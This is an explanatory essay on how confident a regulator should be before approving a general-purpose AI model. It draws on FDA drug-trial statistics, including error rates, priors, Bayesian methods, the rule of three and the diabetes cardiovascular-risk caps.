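# How confident a regulator should be before approving a general-purpose AI model

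## What it means to be confident enough to approve

A government agency must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and a new type of airliner before it can enter service. The agency applies an approval threshold, which is the condition a product must meet before a regulator allows its sale or release. The threshold can't require a product to be harmless, because even approved drugs damage some patients' livers and approved aircraft occasionally crash. Any workable threshold therefore leaves some residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. It also leaves some chance that the regulator has misjudged the size of that risk.

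Governments are now asking whether general-purpose AI models should go through something similar. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, including tasks their developers did not plan for. Suppose a regulator receives a new model with a file of test results like Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The regulator can approve the model, refuse it or ask the developer for more tests. How confident should it be before it approves?

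### Approval regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test a product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as releasing it. The regulator probably has a higher bar for release than the firm does, so its power to refuse approval leads the firm to run more tests than it otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the cost comes from the testing rather than the final decision.

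Under a disclosure rule, models are tested but the regulator cannot block their release. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers of certain large models report some of their test results to the government, but release did not depend on the results. Under liability, a court weighs the evidence after harm has occurred, and a firm that caused the harm pays for it. Of the three approaches, only approval regulation requires someone in government to decide before release how much evidence is enough. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the three often operate side by side, but they doubt that advanced AI yet meets the conditions that make approval workable for drugs.

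Drugs, medical devices and aircraft are the usual comparisons because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) run the best-known approval regimes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, takes most of its design from the FAA. Officials make the comparison too. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should be released after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

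According to the news site MeriTalk, Hassett was speaking on Fox Business after Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that the idea met resistance from the technology industry and within the White House, and that the executive order that followed was lighter. Drugs aren't literally "proven safe" either. The FDA approves drugs that it knows can cause harm, for particular patients, on evidence that could be misleading.

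### Five choices in one sentence

"How confident?" sounds like a request for one number. Answering it takes five choices: which harm, how much of it is acceptable, how sure the regulator must be, for which use, and who bears the doubt when evidence is missing. They fit into one sentence:

> The risk of H in use U is below R, with confidence C, on evidence E.

H is the harm, and it has to be specific. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries judge risk by the severity and likelihood of harm within a particular intended context. "Cyber risk" is too vague to be an H. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading developers' policies on cyber risk and found that they did not set the same kind of threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold was about additional expected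 harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's was about what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

The limit, R, needs a unit. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Without "per plant-year", those figures would mean very little. AI rules mostly set no figure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) looked at the main frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and found that none quantifies acceptable risk.

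Developers usually set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), classes a model as "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios. This threshold includes no probability, so an outsider cannot tell whether a one-in-ten chance of enabling the scenario would make a model critical.

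The use, U, matters because the same product can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Regulators call the purpose and conditions for which they approve a product its intended use. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers a single model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general release with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had a different level of safeguards. Approving Fable 5.1 would not give a regulator a reason to approve Mythos 5.1. Ziosi and colleagues argue that U must include foreseeable misuse as well as the uses the developer has in mind, and they judge the methods for anticipating misuse immature.

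Levy and Perl argue that a public authority should fix R and U before any testing starts, because these are value judgments that engineers should not make in passing. A statistical test would then establish whether the product complies. This is a clean division of labour, but they demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, whose conditions of use can be written down.

The confidence level, C, is how sure the regulator must be that the residual risk is below R. Developers increasingly present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case generally ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that the person deciding must still judge how confident to be that the claim is true. C also has two quite different meanings,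 and the worked example below is mainly about the difference between them.

That leaves E, the evidence, and the question of who loses when there isn't enough of it. US drug law has changed its answer over time. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to deny a drug, so an official with an unanswered question had little time to resolve it. The 1962 amendments extended the period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety, which made missing evidence much more of a problem for the firm.

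The same dispute exists in AI policy. *Taking control* (2023) objects to company policies that let development continue until a test finds a dangerous capability, because finding nothing then counts in the developer's favour. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would instead require the developer to show that risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes that governments decide how much risk to tolerate and that developers be required to demonstrate safety.

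*Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If nobody can show it, a regulator that puts the whole burden of proof on developers will refuse every model, including the harmless ones. A regulator that has to prove danger itself will approve every dangerous model that its tests miss. The choice of who bears the burden of proof can therefore decide the outcome before anyone has looked at a test result.

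Anthropic assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion, describes several evaluations behind it, some run by people and some automated. The finding therefore has a hypothesis (H) and evidence (E), but the hypothesis is only about the model's capability. To turn it into an approval threshold, a regulator would have to add the highest probability of such an attack it would accept, over what period and with which customers using the model, and how confident it wants to be that the risk is within that limit.

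### The two mistakes, in numbers

Suppose H is a harmful answer to a certain kind of criminal request, and the regulator sets R at 1 harmful answer per 100 such requests. The developer gives the model 299 independently drawn requests of this kind. The regulator will approve only if none of the answers is harmful.

A model exactly at the limit should fail, but the regulator would approve it if all 299 answers were harmless. Each answer has a 99% chance of being harmless, so the chance of this is 0.99^299, or about 5%. Approving a product that should have been refused is a false approval, which corresponds to a type I error in a drug trial. Worse models pass less often, so about 5% is the highest false approval rate. The example uses 299 requests to keep this rate under 5%, following *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which gives 299 as the number of clean tests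 required at a harm rate of 1%.

A model ten times safer than the limit, with 1 harmful answer per 1,000 requests, has about a 74% chance of a clean run. In the other 26% of cases, the regulator rejects a model it should have approved. This is a false rejection, known in drug trials as a type II error. The 74% is the test's statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Here, the effect is being ten times safer than the limit. For a model only twice as safe as the limit, the same test has a power of about 22%, so a power figure is useless without the effect size.

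A stricter test can also reject more safe models. If the regulator doubles the test to 598 requests and still allows no harmful answers, false approvals at the limit fall to about 0.2%, but the regulator wrongly refuses 45% of the models that are ten times safer. To reduce both errors, it has to test more and tolerate a few failures. With 1,000 requests and a pass mark of four harmful answers or fewer, false approvals are about 3% and false rejections about 0.4%.

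Suppose the model passes the original test, giving no harmful answers in 299. A statistician can then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true harm rate, running from zero to an upper bound of about 1%. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate, which is different from a 95% probability that this model's harm rate is below 1%.

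That does not follow, because the 95% is a coverage rate, which describes the method and not this particular model. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if people calculate such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of the intervals will, on average, contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* also distinguishes the procedure, which has the 95% property, from the particular interval it produced. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found this misreading in every group that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

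The qualifier "valid applications" also matters. If the 299 requests do not resemble what real users will send, the interval does not describe the harm rate in real use. Kaur shows that a clean run on one mix of requests puts no limit on the harm rate under another mix, unless there is some further reason to link the two.

To turn the test result into a probability that this model is safe, the regulator needs a prior probability, which is the probability it gave to the model being safe before seeing the result. For example, developers might submit 1,000 models, each either unsafe (1 harmful answer per 100 requests) or safe (1 per 1,000), and all of them would take the 299-request test.

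| Unsafe models among the 1,000 | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 667 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 25 | 371 | 6% |
| 900 | 45 | 74 | 38% |

Every row uses the same test with the same 95% coverage rate, but the probability that an approved model is safe ranges from over 99% down to 62%, depending entirely on the share of submitted models that are safe. In the middle row, this probability is 94%, which is close to the coverage rate only because the example starts from even odds that a submitted model is safe.

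A regulator that requires "95% confidence" has to specify whether it means a 95% probability that the claim is true or a test with a false approval rate of at most 5%. The probability is more useful to whoever signs the approval, but it depends on a prior, and a developer and a regulator may never agree on one for a new kind of model. The regulator can fix a test's false approval rate in advance without that agreement.

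## Limiting false approvals: how many trials a drug needs

The FDA sets a false approval rate before it judges whether a drug works. For decades it also asked for two successful trials by default, which makes the rate much lower. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial would normally be enough. Much of the debate about that change depends on the prior probability that a new drug works, although few participants use the term.

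### The two-trial rule

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, but doesn't specify an error rate. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) reprints the legal definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and must allow qualified experts to conclude fairly and responsibly that the drug will do what its label claims. "Well-controlled" means that the trial can separate the drug's effect from the placebo effect, spontaneous recovery and biased observation, usually by comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. The FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, but for effectiveness alone, a false approval means approving a drug that doesn't work.

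The statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA's default was to ask for two trials. Each trial typically uses a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so an inert drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000. To pass two independent trials, it would have to be lucky in both, which lowers the chance to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives these figures.

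The multiplication assumes that the drug gets exactly two trials. If a company could run four trials of an inert drug and submit the best two, its chance of getting two positive results would be about 36 in 10,000, which is one reason the FDA wants to see every relevant trial. The multiplication also assumes that the two trials don't share a flaw. Suppose a drug has an obvious side effect, so patients can guess that they are taking it and then report feeling better. If the trial is repeated exactly, both results could be wrong for the same reason. The FDA therefore considers positive results from two differently designed trials potentially more persuasive than those from an exact repeat.

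A second trial also gives an effective drug a second chance to fail. If each trial has 90% power, both succeed only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so false rejections rise from 10% to 19%. A company can avoid this by running bigger trials. For a given drug effect, the number of patients needed is proportional to

> (z_α + z_β)²

where z_α is 1.96 for a 2.5% error rate and z_β is 1.28 for 90% power. To get the joint power back to 90%, each trial needs about 95% power, which takes roughly 23% more patients per trial.

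By the same formula, one large trial with an error rate of 6 in 10,000 and 90% power needs only about 1.9 times as many patients as an ordinary trial. That is slightly fewer than two ordinary trials need, and the large trial gives the same protection against luck with about half the false rejections. Some companies and academics have worked this way for years. In Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf recalls large heart disease trials that essentially met the statistical criteria of the two-trial rule on their own. Protection against luck is therefore not a very good reason to insist on a second trial. A better reason is that a trial with a different design and different patients may expose a flaw that making the first trial larger would not reveal.

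### How likely an approved drug is to work

To get from the 2.5% to the probability that an approved drug works, the regulator again needs a prior, here the share of drugs entering trials that are effective:

> probability that a drug that passed works = prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × error rate)

With a prior of 30%, power of 90% and an error rate of 2.5%, the probability that a drug works after passing one trial is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.0175), or about 94%. If a drug must pass two trials, the power falls to 81% and the error rate to 0.0625%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 drugs and assumes that every drug that passes is approved.

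| Prior | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Inert drugs approved | Probability that an approved drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | One | 270 | 18 | 94% |
| 30% | Two | 243 | 0.4 | 99.8% |
| 5% | One | 45 | 24 | 65% |
| 5% | Two | 41 | 0.6 | 98.6% |

At a prior of 30%, the second trial keeps out about 17 inert drugs but loses 27 effective ones. At 5%, it keeps out about 23 inert drugs and loses only four or five effective ones. Whether the second trial is worthwhile in either case depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but it is clearly much more worthwhile when few candidates are effective.

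Some priors are well below 5%. During the pandemic, researchers tested large numbers of existing drugs against COVID-19, often with little mechanistic reason to expect a benefit. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* considers several plausible values for the share that were effective, from 0.025% to 3%. Even at 3%, the formula gives only a 53% probability that a drug works after one successful trial with 90% power. At 0.5%, the probability is about 15% after one successful trial and 87% after two.

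### The change to one trial

Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory work on the drug's mechanism or trial results for similar drugs. In February 2026 Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, announced that this exception would become the default.

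They argue that two trials made sense when biologists understood less about how drugs work. A company testing substances with little idea of how they work needs strong protection against lucky results. A modern company usually knows which molecule its drug acts on and can check this in early studies. In the formula, they claim, the prior has gone up.

That could well be true for many drugs, but Prasad and Makary give no estimate of the prior. A successful trial with 90% power and a 2.5% error rate multiplies the odds that a drug works by 0.9 / 0.025, or 36, so confirmatory evidence would have to do the same to fully replace the second trial. If it raised the prior from 30% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by only 3.5, one successful trial would leave a 98.2% probability that the drug works. This is below the 99.8% from two trials, although a regulator might reasonably decide that it is enough.

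Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and its effect later showed up in national death rates. But they picked imatinib because it succeeded. To know how far to trust mechanistic evidence, one would also have to count the drugs that had convincing mechanisms but failed.

Prasad and Makary also object that a single pivotal trial, meaning one designed to support approval, may cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They add that several trials are no safeguard if the control group is poor or the company chooses its statistical analysis after the trial. They also argue that reviewers could examine one trial more closely than two. They are right about design, but bad design would ruin a single trial just as easily.

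The FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", if the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome (a stand-in such as a blood test), or if the trial has some other deficiency. At least the first exception covers cases where the prior is probably low.

Many of the critics objected to the process more than the statistics. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion piece could not replace a detailed explanation, and asked what data the decision was based on and whether the authors had consulted anyone. Califf thought the factors listed in the piece were reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the FDA's drug centre, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he left partly because of the shift and the way the agency announced it.

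Other objections concern the threshold more directly. In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, Harpreet Singh, a former FDA oncology official, notes that diseases such as diabetes affect far more people than most cancers do, and that even a large, well-run trial may not capture all the benefits and risks. The consultant Steven Grossman says that under the old policy a company had to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough, whereas now the FDA has to tell the company that it needs a second.

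Grossman also doubts that the number of one-trial approvals will rise much, since they were already common. According to a count by the research firm AgencyIQ, cited by BioSpace, 66% of the new molecular entities that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024 relied on a single trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies supporting an approval fell steadily, and from 2017 onwards the most common number was one. The share of studies with industry sponsors rose. Kaplan worries about what this means for safety and effectiveness, but we can't tell from a count of studies whether more of the approved drugs are ineffective.

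The FDA followed with formal draft guidance in June 2026, after Makary had resigned. Comments were due by 22 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December, and Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026) reports that the agency still has no permanent commissioner.

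The draft is more careful than the February article. It sets out two ordinary routes to approval on one trial. A company can combine an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA generally expects that evidence to come from other controlled trials, such as a trial of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or the company can run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early-phase data. Such a trial typically has a broad patient population, enough statistical power, little missing data and an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. The FDA may still recommend a second trial if the first leaves out some people who would take the drug or is too small to assess safety.

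The FDA now writes that "the appropriate significance level will depend on the prior". Where scientists don't understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well, a single trial at 0.025 may let through too many false positives. For severe or rare diseases with no good treatment, the agency may allow a less strict significance level, partly because many patients have told it that they would accept less certainty to get drugs sooner.

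The draft gives no figures for these adjustments, but we can calculate one from the formula. Suppose the FDA accepts the 94% probability that one trial provides at a prior of 30%. To reach the same probability at a prior of 5%, it would have to lower the error rate from 2.5% to about 0.3%. A trial with 90% power would then need roughly 54% more patients, which would cost much less than a second trial.

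### When the FDA stops controlling the type I error

If the error rate should depend on the prior, a regulator could instead put the prior into the analysis and set its threshold on the resulting probability. This is the Bayesian approach, and the agency addressed it in FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from January. A Bayesian trial starts with a prior distribution, which says how plausible each possible size of effect is before the trial. The trial data then turn it into a posterior distribution. As Berry Consultants' *Guide to the draft FDA Bayesian guidance 2026* explains, the usual test for success has the form

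> Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that would count (often zero) and c is the required probability. The threshold c is a probability that the claim is true, unlike the coverage rate of a confidence interval.

Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the FDA still insists on controlling the type I error rate when the prior is noninformative, meaning that it adds almost nothing to the trial data. The FDA no longer insists on this when the prior is informative because it draws on earlier trials or related patients, but the company and the agency have to agree on this. Cytel's *FDA’s Bayesian Guidance* notes that these discussions often concern children's medicines and rare diseases, where large trials are hard to run.

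An example shows why the two approaches conflict. Suppose an early trial found a benefit 1.5 standard errors above zero, and a second trial of the same size finds the same benefit. The second trial fails the conventional test, which requires 1.96 standard errors. With a noninformative prior, the probability that the drug has any benefit is about 93%. If the early trial's result is used as the prior, the probability rises to 98%, which passes if c is set at 97.5%.

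If the drug is inert and the early result was luck, the second trial still has a 10% chance of passing, because its result only has to be about 1.3 standard errors above zero. That false approval rate is four times the conventional limit.

Gelman and colleagues see the logic in not using the conventional type I error rate here. It is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, and the earlier evidence may already count against that assumption. In the example, an inert drug would also have needed luck in the early trial. Its chance of passing, counted over both trials, is again 2.5%, provided that the company would have used the early trial whatever its result. The calculation no longer holds if the company uses only favourable early trials. Gelman and colleagues are similarly concerned that companies could choose a favourable prior, and recommend that companies state the prior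 clearly and let reviewers see how much it influences the result.

### A threshold with two parts

The Bayesian test separates the size of the effect from the probability of reaching it. The FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) made a similar separation without a prior. For a vaccine to count as successful, the trial's best estimate of efficacy had to be at least 50%, meaning at most half as many cases among vaccinated people as in an equally large placebo group. The lower end of the confidence interval around that estimate also had to be above 30%.

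Either condition can fail while the other holds. The table uses simplified 95% intervals for trials with two equal groups, where 95% is how often the method's intervals would contain the true value over repeated trials.

| Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Estimated efficacy | Lower end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 14% | Fails, too uncertain |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 36% | Passes |
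| 600 | 1,000 | 40% | 34% | Fails, too weak |

The first and second vaccines look equally good, but the first trial had too few cases to rule out a nearly useless product. A rule based only on the estimate would have passed that vaccine anyway. The third trial was large enough to show fairly precisely that its vaccine was mediocre, yet the vaccine would have passed a rule based only on the lower limit.

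Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* described the 50% efficacy minimum as an apparent precedent for a product approval. The FDA later removed it and asked companies to justify their estimates and intervals instead. Regulators can revise an explicit threshold, but while this one was in force, every manufacturer could see how effective its vaccine had to be.

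### The prior for an AI model

A regulator of general-purpose AI models could copy the form of the vaccine rule quite easily, with one limit for the estimated rate of harmful answers and another for the upper bound on that rate. Choosing a prior would be harder. As with drugs, the same test result supports different levels of confidence under different priors, so a developer and a critic could accept every number in a test report and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

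Drug regulators can narrow such disagreements with other evidence. They may know which enzyme a drug blocks, what happens to patients who lack that enzyme, and how five similar drugs performed. A general-purpose model has no mechanism that is understood as well. Its developer trains it on data instead of specifying how it should handle each task, and can't yet use its internal workings to predict how it will behave on all of them. Earlier models provide some evidence, as other drugs in a class do, but developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't, and earlier models provide the least evidence about those new abilities.

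Such a model would be an obvious candidate for a second trial by the standards of the February article, since "pluripotent" describes it fairly well. The FDA's preference for trials with different designs applies here too. If the test questions don't cover some way of misusing the model, repeating them won't reveal it, so the regulator would learn more from a second team with its own methods.

The regulator could also lower the error rate it allows to suit the lowest prior it takes seriously, as in the move from 2.5% to 0.3% for drugs. People would then need to agree only on how pessimistic a prior the test should allow for, even if they disagree about the prior itself. Developers of safe models would face larger tests or more false rejections as a result.

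## Ruling out harm: caps on risk and the sample sizes they demand

A trial of whether a drug works starts by assuming that the drug does nothing, and the company has to show otherwise. If the company tests for side effects in the same way, it starts by assuming that the drug does no harm, and a trial too small to detect harm will leave that assumption in place.

Suppose equal numbers of patients take a new drug or a placebo, and nine people in each group have a heart attack or stroke. A standard test finds no difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio (the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo) runs from about 0.4 to 2.5, so the result is compatible with a drug that doubles the risk.

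Before anyone can show that a harm is small, the regulator has to set a cap on how much risk is acceptable. It can then require the upper bound of the confidence interval to fall below that cap. A small trial now counts against the company because it produces a wide interval. The 95% is again a coverage rate, so with a two-sided interval, a drug whose true risk is exactly at the cap passes only 2.5% of the time.

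### What zero events can prove

Some harms are so rare that a trial records none at all, but there is still an upper bound. If a drug harms each patient with probability p, the chance that n independent patients all escape is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three, and the earlier example of 299 harmless answers and a 1% limit uses the same calculation.

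In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications. The rule holds for samples of more than about 30 patients. After 60 operations without a complication, the upper bound on a surgeon's complication rate is still 5%.

The bound is useful as a pass mark, but it is a poor estimate of the actual risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions when they are used later to compare options. Suppose a new drug caused no liver failure in 100 patients, while an older drug causes it in 1% of patients. A regulator who treated the new drug's 3% bound as its actual risk would prefer the older drug, even if everything known about the new drug's chemistry suggests it is safe for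 the liver. The paper recommends putting that knowledge into a prior and using the whole posterior distribution.

### How many patients regulators ask for

American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on patient numbers for drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. Their guideline, ICH E1, appears in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995). The table applies the rule of three to its numbers.

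| Patients | Length of treatment | 95% upper bound if none has the harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any, including short-term | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

The guideline gives the 3% figure for the 100 patients and states that clinical development is not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A trial programme with 1,500 patients has a 78% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm, but only a 14% chance for a 1-in-10,000 harm. If two million people later took the drug, the rarer harm would affect 200 of them. Even when a case turns up, doctors may not be able to tell whether the drug caused it.

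These numbers also provide little evidence about harms that take more than a year to develop, or about patients whom the trials excluded. And they are too small to detect a modest increase in an event that is already common. Some elderly patients will have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, so the company can't expect zero events and has to compare rates. The guideline makes an exception for such cases. Where a drug may add to a high background rate of illness or death, companies may need trials large enough to detect an increase of a stated size.

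Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* that regulators have not updated the guideline since 1995 and that it gives no rationale for its thresholds. They counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines but 333 for rare-disease medicines. If none of those 333 people suffered a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.9%. Across all the medicines, the yearly median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Much of this decline may be reasonable, since rare diseases have few patients to recruit and dying patients may accept more uncertainty, but it means regulators can now rule out less harm than they could before.

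### The rosiglitazone scare

Before 2008, the FDA approved diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar. The trials were too short to check whether lower blood sugar also meant fewer heart attacks, which seemed a natural hope because diabetes raises the risk of heart disease.

Rosiglitazone, approved in 1999, cast doubt on that hope. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials, many of them small. They found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. In an interview, *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology*, Nissen recalls finding the data on the manufacturer's website. The company had posted its trial results as part of a legal settlement over unpublished antidepressant trials.

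The finding caused a public row and a congressional investigation, although many researchers criticised its methods. Turner (2020) discloses in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* having told an FDA hearing in 2007 that the analysis deserved no weight. The FDA's advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market. The agency restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial substantially reduced its concern.

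Rosiglitazone may therefore have been much safer than it looked in 2007. But nobody could tell at the time, because the evidence was consistent with both a trivial increase in risk and a near doubling. In July 2008 another panel of advisers voted 14 to 2 to recommend a long-term cardiovascular trial, or equivalent evidence, for all new drugs that lower blood sugar.

### Two caps, 1.8 and 1.3

The FDA's December 2008 guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus*, set two caps on the cardiovascular risk ratio. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper bound of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the bound was above 1.3 and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the company would generally have to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. A company that had already shown this before applying generally needed no further trial.

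An independent committee that did not know who had taken the drug had to judge which reported events were really heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. The FDA also asked companies to enrol older and sicker patients, because they were likely to take the drug and would have enough events to count.

The FDA also set a condition on the best estimate. Its example was an estimated ratio of 1.5, which would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. An interval that narrow takes about 460 events, and its lower end would be about 1.25, so the trial would have shown fairly clearly that the drug was harmful.

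The size of such a trial depends on the number of events, and patients matter mainly as a source of them. With two equal groups and d events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√d. To pass, the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors has to be below the logarithm of the cap. If the true ratio is 1, the estimate will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero in 90% of trials. For 90% power, then, both distances have to fit under the cap:

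> (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d = ln cap
>
> d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln cap)²

This gives about 122 events for a cap of 1.8 and about 611 for a cap of 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, a company needs about 6,000 patient-years for the looser cap and about 30,000 for the stricter one. Real trials set targets close to these. SUSTAIN-6, Novo Nordisk's pre-approval trial of semaglutide, enrolled 3,297 patients and was designed to reach at least 122 events. *A randomized, placebo-controlled study of the cardiovascular safety* describes a trial of the drug omarigliptin that aimed for 632 events to test the cap of 1.3 with 90% power.

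So the FDA could approve a drug with about a fifth of the events it eventually wanted, and the same formula shows the risk it took in the meantime.

| True risk ratio | Chance of passing the 1.8 cap with 122 events | Chance of passing the 1.3 cap with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

A drug that raised the risk by 30% had a 44% chance of meeting the 1.8 cap. The post-approval trial would very probably have detected the added risk, but by then patients might have been taking the drug for years. But a company with a harmless drug could start selling it without waiting for the other 489 events.

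Companies often used early results from a trial to pass the 1.8 cap while the same trial continued towards the 1.3 cap. If those results became public, patients and doctors might change their behaviour and spoil the rest of the trial. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) reports that Sanofi withdrew its application for lixisenatide in 2013 to avoid this. Novo Nordisk showed the early results for one of its insulins only to a small group inside the company that excluded senior management.

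### What the trials found

By 2018 companies had completed eight trials under the guidance, and none found an increased risk of the combined cardiovascular outcome. An FDA staff background paper for an advisory meeting that October compares the evidence before and after the trials. When the agency reviewed alogliptin in 2008, it had 18 cardiovascular events from the whole development programme, compared with 621 in the later trial. If the events had split evenly between two equal groups, the upper bound on the risk ratio would have fallen from about 2.5 to 1.17. For saxagliptin, the number of events rose from 40 to 1,222.

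Some drugs protected the heart. Empagliflozin reduced the combined outcome by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%, and liraglutide reduced the combined outcome by 13%. In 2016 the FDA approved empagliflozin for preventing cardiovascular death in patients with type 2 diabetes and heart disease, the first such approval for a diabetes drug. According to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*, results like these led American and European diabetes specialists to revise their treatment advice.

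The trials also found harms that the caps didn't cover. More patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure. The alogliptin trial showed an increase of similar size that was not statistically significant, and FDA staff could not say whether a longer trial would have confirmed it. Canagliflozin's trials found more amputations, while the empagliflozin trial did not. Neither heart failure nor amputation was part of the combined outcome, so a drug could pass both caps before anyone knew whether it raised the risk of either.

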